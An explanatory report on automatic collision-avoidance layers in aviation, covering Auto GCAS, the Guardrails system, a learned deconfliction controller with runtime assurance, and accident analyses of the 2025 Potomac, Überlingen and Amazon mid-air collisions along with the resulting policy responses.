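An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second loses 125 metres of height every second. If the roll takes one second, the automatic recovery uses about 340 metres and must start 2.7 seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground. A pilot who pulls up at a more comfortable 3 g needs about 550 metres and must start 4.4 seconds before. An attentive pilot will therefore usually have begun to recover before the system needs to act.

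The designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Preventing collisions came last because fighter pilots train close to the ground and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. In one study that Hobbs and Li cite, a pilot thought a single mistake would probably be enough to make pilots switch such a system off.

Delaying the recovery leaves little room for error. In the example, if the map showed the ground 50 metres too low, the recovery would start 0.4 seconds too late, so the designers need to add a buffer for such errors.

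The pilot can override Auto GCAS at any time, and the system returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. In one case, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up, and the student then regained consciousness and pulled harder.

### The record

In its first save, Auto GCAS pulled an F-16 out of a steep strafing attack a split second before the jet would have hit the ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved by July 2020. By late 2023, Hobbs and Li put the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

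The Air Force News Agency's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012) reports 34 F-16 ground collisions and 24 deaths between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 collisions a year. Ten saves in just under six years is about 1.7 a year, which is plausible given the earlier rate, although fleet size and flying hours will have differed. Calculating a risk ratio requires the number of crashes the system failed to prevent as well as the number of saves. Kevin Price, a fighter specialist at AFRL, says the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 models that first received it.

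This is strong evidence that a fixed layer can safely take control of a real aircraft. The layer has improved with use, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that test pilots still check fixes for problems found in service. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

Like TCAS, though, Auto GCAS backs up trained pilots who seldom need it. Lockheed Martin says more than 600 F-16s have the system. If all of them had carried it for the nine years to 2023, it would have made about one save per 450 aircraft-years.

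### When the obstacle can move

Engineers can load a terrain map before take-off because the ground does not move. To avoid another aircraft, the system has to get that aircraft's position by sensor or radio during the flight, and the other aircraft can turn towards the one the system is protecting.

AFRL and Lockheed Martin have built Auto ACAS, an air-to-air version of Auto GCAS, and combined the two systems. The combined system did well in flight tests in 2017. It was not in service when AFRL described it a few years later, because the aircraft had no suitable data link for exchanging their positions. The link used in the tests could not go into service for technical and logistical reasons. AFRL expected the F-35 to face the same obstacle.

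The Air Force had good reason to want the system, since it had been losing an average of one F-16 a year to mid-air collisions. The software for choosing a manoeuvre was ready, but it lacked dependable information about the other aircraft. Operators of urban drones would face the same problem with far more aircraft.

### Blending the pilot's commands with a backup

Auto GCAS overrides the pilot completely. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a gentler method on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified to test experimental flight controls. During five flights in September 2024, the Guardrails system completed 14 planned trials with limits on g-force, altitude and area. A human pilot tried to break the limits.

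Guardrails mixes two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The factor λ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the remaining safety margin, h:

λ = e^(−βh)

The designer chooses β, which sets how close to the limit the backup begins to have a noticeable effect. As an invented example, suppose the pilot rolls towards a forbidden area at 40 degrees a second while the backup commands 20 degrees a second the other way. In the table, the margin is in seconds and β = 0.5.

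| Margin left | λ | Resulting roll |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.007 | 40 degrees a second towards the area |
| 5 seconds | 0.08 | 35 towards |
| 2 seconds | 0.37 | 18 towards |
| 1 second | 0.61 | 4 towards |
| None | 1 | 20 away |

Guardrails starts correcting the pilot before the margin runs out, unlike a Simplex monitor. It also avoids the optimisation problem that an ordinary barrier-function filter has to solve at each step.

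The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, which the computer simulates from the aircraft's present state. If the simulated turn finishes without breaking a limit, the present state is in the safe set, and the smallest margin during the turn determines λ.

The choice of backup therefore determines which states count as safe. At 200 metres a second, a turn banked at 60 degrees has a radius of about 2,350 metres, while one banked at 75 degrees has a radius of about 1,090 metres. If we ignore the time needed to roll, an aircraft flying straight at a boundary 2,000 metres away is outside the safe set if the backup is the first turn, but inside it if the backup is the second. The steeper turn also subjects the pilot to 3.9 g instead of 2 g, close to the 4 g limit in the tests.

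### What happened at the limits

In one trial, the pilot tried to fly above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and below a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft crossed neither. In another, the pilot flew straight at the edge of a forbidden area. Guardrails turned the jet parallel to the edge and kept it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll across.

Singletary and colleagues report that the aircraft satisfied its safety constraints in every test, but their measurements show the g-force exceeding its limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails limited only the commanded g-force, and the real aircraft followed commands less closely than the simplified model did. An extra margin on the command could correct this.

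The jet also bounced gently up and down near the altitude limits. As it approached a limit, λ rose and the backup pushed it away. Then λ fell, and the pilot pushed towards the limit again. A more aggressive blend would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control.

Fourteen successes are weak evidence of reliability, since even a system that failed one trial in six would have about an 8% chance of passing all fourteen trials.

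A pilot who tries to break the limits is a reasonable stand-in for a badly trained network, because the guarantee does not depend on why a command is unsafe. But the theorem behind Guardrails assumes that the command varies continuously with the aircraft's state. A network whose only commands are to slow down, hold speed or accelerate violates this assumption, since a tiny change in state can switch its command.

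Singletary and colleagues also intend Guardrails to supervise AI pilots, but in the published tests it supervised only a human pilot, and there were no other aircraft to avoid. They list avoiding nearby aircraft as future work, which would require an evasive backup manoeuvre and a safety margin based on the distance between the aircraft.

### A learned controller on a Cessna

A network trained by reinforcement learning to avoid other aircraft was flown in 2021 on a Cessna Caravan near Moses Lake, Washington. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes the project, which Boeing led.

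The network trained on about a million simulated two-dimensional encounters, equivalent to three years of flying. It had to stay at least 1,000 metres from one other aircraft and then return to its route. It earned 100 points for doing both, lost 10 if it kept its distance but did not return to its route, and lost 100 if it came too close.

Connecting the network's output straight to the aircraft's controller caused oscillations, so the software instead ran the network forward in the simple simulator to plan a complete detour of 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, for the existing autopilot to fly. Planning took less than 60 milliseconds. The simulator limited turns to 3 degrees a second, although the Caravan could manage 5, so the autopilot had some turning ability in reserve. A monitor can also check a planned detour before the aircraft commits to it, as with the escape plans in Black-Box Simplex.

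In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the system avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. The simulation assumed that the other aircraft held its course and that both positions were known exactly. Osipychev and colleagues left the flight data to a separate paper, so the 98% does not measure performance in flight.

They consider the 2% failure rate too high for the system to work alone, and call for adding a safety layer. But in most of the failures, the aircraft started so close together that the conflict was probably unavoidable. A safety layer that could only turn the aircraft would probably have failed in those cases too. It would need to make them climb or descend, or to act before they came so close.

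The design provides for an external monitor that tracks how far the aircraft strays from the planned detour and can request a new plan or switch to a backup mode. Osipychev and colleagues refer readers to a companion paper by Cofer's team, *Flight Test of a Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Run-Time Assurance* (2022). In slides from 2023, Cofer extends the approach to several obstacles, including a moving weather cell, and presents a case with an intentionally defective network.

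### How a monitor can cause harm

A monitor that can take control can also do so wrongly. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) looked for such hazards in a hypothetical test called Have Leash before anyone designed the system. A neural network would fly either VISTA or a Learjet into formation with an aircraft flown by a human, and a fixed monitor would keep the two aircraft apart and inside the test area.

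The analysis covers how each signal between the parts of the system could be unsafe. A command might be wrong, missing, badly timed, or too long or too short. The table gives some of the results for the monitor.

| Unsafe action by the monitor | Possible cause | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a dangerous command | The other aircraft reports a false position | Compare the report with earlier ones and with what the aircraft can physically do |
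| Sends a dangerous command | An operator enters the wrong separation distance | Make the units obvious and check that the value is reasonable |
| Sends a command that the aircraft misreads | The monitor uses feet per second, but the receiver expects knots | Use the units the receiver expects |
| Acts too late | The calculation overruns, or two clocks drift apart | Leave spare computing time and use one clock |
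| Sends no command | No safe command exists | Alert the safety pilot |

If the receiver interpreted a speed of 400 feet per second (about 237 knots) as 400 knots, the aircraft would fly nearly 70% too fast. A proof of the monitor's logic would not catch this unit error, because it lies in the connection between two parts that each work correctly.

A correct command can also be dangerous if the designers left a hazard out of the monitor's rules. The monitor in Have Leash does not account for jet wash, the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft. The monitor could keep its aircraft at the required distance and still steer it into that air, where it might lose control.

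Hobbs and colleagues also require the monitor to act only when necessary, and leave the acceptable rates of false alarms and missed dangers to be set at the design stage.

An envelope monitor and a safety pilot back up the monitor. The envelope monitor hands control to the pilot if quantities such as speed or g-force leave a permitted range, and the pilot can also take over at any time. The pilot matters most when position data are wrong, because the network and both monitors receive the same reports, whereas the pilot can look out of the window. With no pilot aboard, a delivery drone would need another independent way to detect nearby aircraft.

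### Tests with real traffic

No published flight test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined a learned controller, a fixed monitor that can override it, and real traffic. Other tests have covered parts of this combination.

NASA and the helicopter maker Sikorsky tested ACAS Xr, the rotorcraft version of ACAS X, against real traffic in 2023. This fixed avoidance software was not supervising a learned controller. In about 60 scripted encounters, a Black Hawk flew on a collision course with an S-76 helicopter. Aerospace America describes one in which the S-76 automatically turned onto a safe heading about a minute before the potential collision. Pilots on both helicopters were ready to intervene, but no software failure required them to. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) reports on the tests.

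Small drones have flown with learned controllers and runtime assurance together. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), the drones stood in for spacecraft on an inspection task, which is very different from keeping aircraft apart over a city. NASA's drone tests were closer to the urban problem. Ancel (2024) describes a safety system that runs independently of an unassured autopilot and can carry out emergency actions automatically or through a pilot.

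In July 2026, the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA announced the first flight of an F-16 fitted with a kit that lets an AI agent control it. A pilot on board can switch between human and AI control (D'Urso, 2026, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*). Under an earlier programme, an AI agent had already flown the VISTA test aircraft in a dogfight. VISTA's built-in safety limits restrict the aircraft's own motion but do not by themselves keep it away from an opponent.

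Civil tests in 2026 have also not covered the full combination. Military Aerospace's *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (2026) describes flights that tested ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft near airports, with remote pilots and simulated traffic.

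## Accidents in which the last layer was silent, contradicted or misinformed

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The jet's TCAS worked as designed. It warned the pilots of traffic 19 seconds before the collision but gave no instructions for avoiding the helicopter.

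### The layers before TCAS

The helicopter was following a published route down the river, and the jet was about to cross that route to land on runway 33. In her testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) chairwoman Jennifer Homendy said that a helicopter at the route's 200-foot ceiling would pass only about 75 feet below a landing airliner, and even closer if it flew farther from the east bank. The FAA had not designed the route to separate helicopters from airliners, but some Army pilots believed that it did. Investigators analysed 523 helicopter flights and found that 260 exceeded the route's altitude limits at some point. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

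One air traffic controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, including 12 aircraft in the 90 seconds before the collision. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, then 6.5 nautical miles away. An instructor on the helicopter reported that the jet was in sight and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved. This made the helicopter crew responsible for keeping clear of the jet, with no set distance to maintain. The ordinary minimum would have been 1.5 miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically.

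The jet was one of five airliners approaching from the south in the dark. Homendy says local helicopter crews had a habit of reporting traffic in sight before they had found it, and thinks the instructor had probably picked up the habit.

The short-term conflict alert then sounded in the control tower, and the controller responded about six seconds later. In the previous half hour, the same alert could be heard in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. Researchers estimate that 81% to 87% of such alerts are nuisances, so controllers can learn to discount them. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. As the controller gave that instruction, someone on the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, and the crew never heard the words "pass behind".

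The mistaken report that the helicopter crew could see the jet weakened most of the layers, even though a diagram would show the controller, the two crews and TCAS as separate protections. The report gave the controller a reason to attend to other aircraft. The jet's pilots could hear the controller approve visual separation, so they may have felt less need to look for the helicopter themselves, but nobody knows whether they were listening.

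The jet was turning towards the runway at about 450 feet when TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic". Under the airline's manual, pilots were to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. Both pilots were busy with the landing, and the helicopter's lights were hard to distinguish from those of the city. The crew pulled back on the controls about one second before impact.

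### Why TCAS goes quiet near the ground

TCAS gives less advice as an aircraft gets lower. The limits in the table come from the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Each limit can shift by 100 feet so that TCAS does not switch repeatedly between modes at a single height.

| Height above the ground | What TCAS withholds |
|---|---|
| Below 1,450 feet | Instructions to descend faster |
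| Below 1,100 feet | Instructions to descend |
| Below 1,000 feet | All resolution advisories |
| Below 500 feet | All spoken alerts |

A low aircraft instructed to descend could hit the ground, which explains the first two limits. The third was set because aircraft waiting on the ground to depart used to set off resolution advisories in aircraft that were landing, and the technology of the time offered no good way to tell the two apart. Modern transponders can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, but according to the NTSB, nobody adjusted the limits. Wagner's slides for the board's final meeting, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), describe the limits as a trade-off against nuisance alerts.

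For a descending aircraft, all resolution advisories stop at 900 feet. The jet descended from about 450 feet to 278 feet in its last 19 seconds. At that rate, it would have passed 900 feet more than a minute before the collision, long before the helicopter was close enough to trigger an advisory. Many of the airline's pilots whom investigators interviewed did not know this cutoff height.

A safety proof for TCAS would have to assume that the system may act whenever it detects a danger, and that assumption was false in Washington. In Simplex architecture terms, the monitor detected the threat but had no fallback controller to switch to. Improving the advice TCAS gives at higher altitudes would not have helped, because the designers had ruled out giving that advice at the altitude of this encounter.

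The same altitude limits would make TCAS nearly useless for a delivery drone. US rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet, where TCAS issues no resolution advisories. A fixed layer for such drones needs different rules, and the airline record cannot show how well they would work.

### What newer equipment would have shown

Investigators simulated what the two crews would have seen with other equipment. Much of that equipment uses Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), in which aircraft use satellites to find their positions and then broadcast them. Sending these broadcasts is called ADS-B Out, and receiving them is called ADS-B In. The United States requires ADS-B Out in most controlled airspace but did not require ADS-B In.

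| Equipment | First alert before the collision | What the crew would have learned |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS II on the jet (the actual equipment) | 19 seconds | That there was traffic |
| ACAS Xa on the jet | About 27 seconds | That there was traffic, with no instruction |
| ADS-B In with spoken alerts on the jet | 59 seconds, then again at 35 | Its direction, distance and whether it was lower |
| Tablet application on the helicopter | 48 seconds | The jet's direction, distance and height |

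The helicopter was not broadcasting its position by ADS-B. The jet could still have received the helicopter's position, because ground stations relay the radar positions of aircraft with a working transponder.

The tablets in the last row were already on the helicopter. But pilots usually strapped them to their thighs, and Army crews told the NTSB that they did not watch the tablets during low flight because flying took all their attention. The application could give spoken warnings, but the crew's helmets had no connection to receive them. It also gave none below 250 feet, and the helicopter was 9 feet above that at the time of the simulated alert.

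An alert at 59 seconds would have given the jet's pilots 40 more seconds than they had. They would still have had to find one dim light among many and decide what to do, so the simulation shows when they would have learned of the helicopter, but not whether they would have avoided it.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested the collision avoidance by running the encounter at least 100 times for each setting, with different surveillance errors. It counted a near mid-air collision when the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

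| Change | Reduction in the risk of a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|
| TCAS II on the jet, with advisories allowed down to 300 feet | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with advisories allowed down to 300 feet | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, with no change to the jet's limits | More than 50% |

Most of the benefit on the jet would have come from lowering the limit, since ACAS Xa currently has the same limits as TCAS II and would not have issued an advisory either. The helicopter version, ACAS Xr, was still in development. In some runs it could not alert the crew because its draft rules turned alerts off below 200 feet.

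These reductions assume that pilots obey every resolution advisory within five seconds. In the European radar study described earlier, only 58.7% of crews responded correctly. If the rest got no benefit, a 90% reduction would shrink to about 53%. That estimate is too pessimistic, because a weak response can still help, but assuming full compliance is too optimistic for a crew about to land.

The simulations also repeated only one encounter, which had ended in a collision, so they showed the benefit of lower limits but did not show how many unnecessary advisories other crews would get on approach. An abrupt climb during approach disrupts the landing and can bring an aircraft closer to departing traffic. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate whether lower limits are feasible, and to require them only if they prove safe.

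### What Congress has agreed

The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the board issued 50 recommendations. They include fitting ACAS X to new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and requiring ADS-B In wherever aircraft must already use ADS-B Out. When the board published its final report, no airline was operating an ACAS Xa system, although the technical standard dated from 2018. The delay was partly because Europe did not accept the standard until 2025.

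The Senate passed its response, the ROTOR Act, in December 2025, and the House passed a different bill, the ALERT Act, in April 2026. The NTSB (2026) had refused to support the House bill as introduced because it fell short on ADS-B In. In comparing that version with the recommendations, the NTSB also objected that the bill would send the evaluation of lower altitude limits to a rule-making committee and would not require aircraft to be retrofitted if the evaluation succeeded.

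House and Senate leaders agreed on the main civil provisions on 17 November, but *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that the rules for military aircraft were still unresolved. They announced a final deal on 7 December. Under the deal described in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026), aircraft that must already broadcast their positions would also have to receive such broadcasts by the end of 2031. Larger aircraft would need systems built into the cockpit. *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) adds that routine and proficiency military flights would no longer be exempt from broadcasting. Both chambers still had to vote.

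The deal calls only for an FAA plan to advance ACAS X, whereas the board wanted a requirement to install it. Congress has therefore put more weight on informing pilots earlier than on strengthening the layer that gives them instructions. Earlier information could prevent many encounters from becoming urgent, but a pilot needs time to use it, and a drone without a pilot would need software to turn it into a manoeuvre.

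### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS II, and the two systems gave correct, coordinated advice. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, published its report in 2004.

The two aircraft were flying level at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. A single controller in Zurich was working at two stations, and maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual display of the short-term conflict alert. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on their own equipment and tried to telephone Zurich, but could not get through.

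The Zurich controller noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the TCAS instruction, but the controller repeated the instruction to descend, and the crew followed the controller. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

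A simplified calculation shows that the mixture of rules caused the danger. In it, each crew responds five seconds after its instruction and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. The table gives the vertical distance between the aircraft when their paths crossed.

| Tupolev follows | Boeing follows | Height between them |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS (climb) | TCAS (descend) | 1,550 feet |
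| The controller (descend) | The controller (stay level) | 950 feet |
| TCAS (climb) | The controller (stay level) | 775 feet |
| The controller (descend) | TCAS (descend) | 175 feet |

In the real encounter, TCAS also instructed the Boeing's crew to descend faster, which used up the little margin that remained. Either source of instructions would have kept the aircraft well apart if both crews had followed it.

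A proof that coordinated TCAS advice prevents collisions has to assume that each aircraft follows its part of the advice. The Tupolev's crew did not, though they had some excuse, since the BFU found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The separate proofs for two sidestepping drones, described earlier, also depend on each drone doing its part.

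### Who yields

In November 2003, ICAO amended its procedures to state explicitly that a resolution advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The airline in the Washington accident had the same rule in its manual, so the NTSB thinks the crew would probably have obeyed an advisory if TCAS had issued one.

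Giving priority to TCAS makes sense because the two aircraft's units exchange their planned manoeuvres and update them about once a second. A controller works from slower radar and usually cannot see which way TCAS is directing each aircraft. Over Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported their descent only 13 seconds before the collision, and the controller did not take in the message. But TCAS has less information about the wider traffic, the terrain and the controller's plan, so its priority lasts only for the few seconds when avoiding the immediate threat matters most.

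The designers also changed the software. TCAS could already reverse an advisory, for example from "descend" to "climb", but the version in service in 2002 could fail to do so when needed if both aircraft were climbing or both descending at nearly the same height. Version 7.1 detects this situation. If one crew does not comply, it reverses the advisory for the crew that does and gives the other aircraft a compatible one. The European Union required the new version on all aircraft covered by its TCAS rule from December 2015.

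The priority rule makes pilots less likely to follow the wrong instruction. If one does so anyway, the software change is meant to prevent a collision, but it needs time to detect the problem and at least one crew that will reverse course.

A designer can easily specify that the fixed layer overrides the learned controller on one aircraft, but it is much harder to ensure that every nearby aircraft applies a compatible rule. Suppose that one company's drones let the fixed layer override the network, while another company's drones let a central traffic service override both. If the fixed layers coordinate a right turn for the second drone but the service instructs it to turn left, it will follow the service while the first drone follows its fixed layer, as happened with the two crews at Überlingen.

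A common standard would have to specify at least which command has priority, how an aircraft announces that its fixed layer has taken over, and when normal control resumes. Each learned controller would also have to act on that announcement from other drones. Otherwise it might mistake another drone's emergency manoeuvre for an ordinary change of course and respond in a way that counteracts it. Testing one drone with its own safety layer would not reveal this fault, because it appears only when drones with different systems interact.

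### When the data are missing or false

In September 2006, a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided over the Brazilian Amazon, and all 154 people on the Boeing died. The business jet's transponder had stopped transmitting without its crew noticing, so TCAS gave neither crew a warning. The software had no data on the other aircraft, so the missing warning was not a software error. FAA guidance reproduced by the NTSB states that TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft whose transponder is off.

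The Black Hawk in Washington had less serious transponder faults. A broken solder joint made it send the wrong aircraft address, and incorrect settings stopped its ADS-B broadcasts. The transponder still answered radar and TCAS, so these faults did not cause the accident. Seven other helicopters in the battalion had also stopped broadcasting ADS-B during 2023, and the Army had no regular check that would have found the problem. A wrong address can be dangerous if a nearby aircraft uses the same one, because avoidance systems use addresses to tell aircraft apart and, in TCAS, to break ties.

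False data can be worse than missing data because they can produce an instruction in the wrong direction. Suppose another aircraft is 300 feet below but its transponder reports it 100 feet above. TCAS may advise a descent, and at 1,500 feet a minute the descending aircraft would reach the other's true height in 12 seconds. A proof might show that descending is the right response to the reported position, but it would rest on the false assumption that the report was correct.

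Interference can also trigger TCAS advisories about aircraft that do not exist. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching the same Washington airport received such advisories, and some abandoned their landings. At a Senate hearing later that month, Senator Ted Cruz attributed the alerts to the Secret Service and the Navy testing anti-drone equipment on frequencies close to those TCAS uses.

Deliberate interference is also possible. In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory on two weaknesses in TCAS II that researchers had demonstrated in a laboratory. An attacker could use one to make false aircraft appear and possibly trigger resolution advisories, and the other to stop TCAS from issuing them. CISA considered an attack outside the laboratory unlikely because it would require very specific conditions. Operators can remove the second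 weakness by moving to ACAS X or a transponder that meets a newer standard, but CISA listed no remedy for the first.

The priority rule makes false data more harmful, because the crew must normally follow an advisory even if a controller can see that no aircraft is there. An automatic layer on a drone would follow advisories even more reliably. This helps when its information is right, but removes the chance that a doubtful pilot will look outside and ignore a false alarm.

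A separate sensor and plausibility checks on reported positions can reduce the danger, but a strict check may reject a real aircraft whose data look odd.

### Counting the encounters that ended safely

Investigators study collisions because the layers failed, so their reports would describe failures even if the layers almost always worked. The reports are good evidence of how the layers can fail, but not of how often they do.

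EUROCONTROL's estimate implies that, over 30 years in Europe, TCAS prevents about seven mid-air collisions and fails to prevent three. Accident reports alone give a poor sense of this proportion, because they would cover the three failures in detail but nobody could identify the prevented collisions with certainty. The estimate comes from a model and cannot be closely confirmed with so few events, but it suggests that the last layer is useful even though it sometimes fails.

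Counting advisories would overstate the benefit of TCAS. Ground receivers recorded an average of about 15 TCAS resolution advisories a month within 10 nautical miles of the Washington airport between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Homendy. That is about 360 over two years. Most of those encounters would probably have ended safely without TCAS, since its advisories often go to pilots who can already see each other or are about to level off.

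Pilots' compliance is easier to measure, and it remains poor long after Überlingen. In the European study, crews responded correctly to only about a third of plain "climb" and "descend" advisories, the kind both crews received in 2002. The priority rule removed an ambiguity but did not make pilots respond as the designers assumed. Automatic execution would improve compliance more than another change to the rule.

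TCAS gave no resolution advisory over Washington because it never gives one to an airliner descending below 900 feet, in any encounter. A good average for TCAS is therefore not evidence of protection at those heights. A regulator judging a fixed layer for drones would need separate results for each condition in which the layer limits its own action, such as low altitude, poor position data or a nearby aircraft without a transponder.

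Close passes could provide some of those results before an accident does. Radar data from January 2018 to February 2025 showed 348 encounters in which a helicopter on one of the two river routes came within 500 feet of an aeroplane. The FAA had the data but had not used them to track these encounters. A separate computer system flagged 874 events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and the FAA's reviewers classed none of them as near mid-air collisions. Homendy attributes this to subjective reviews that focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. The board has asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of them, which would let people outside the FAA see where the layers were relied on too heavily.
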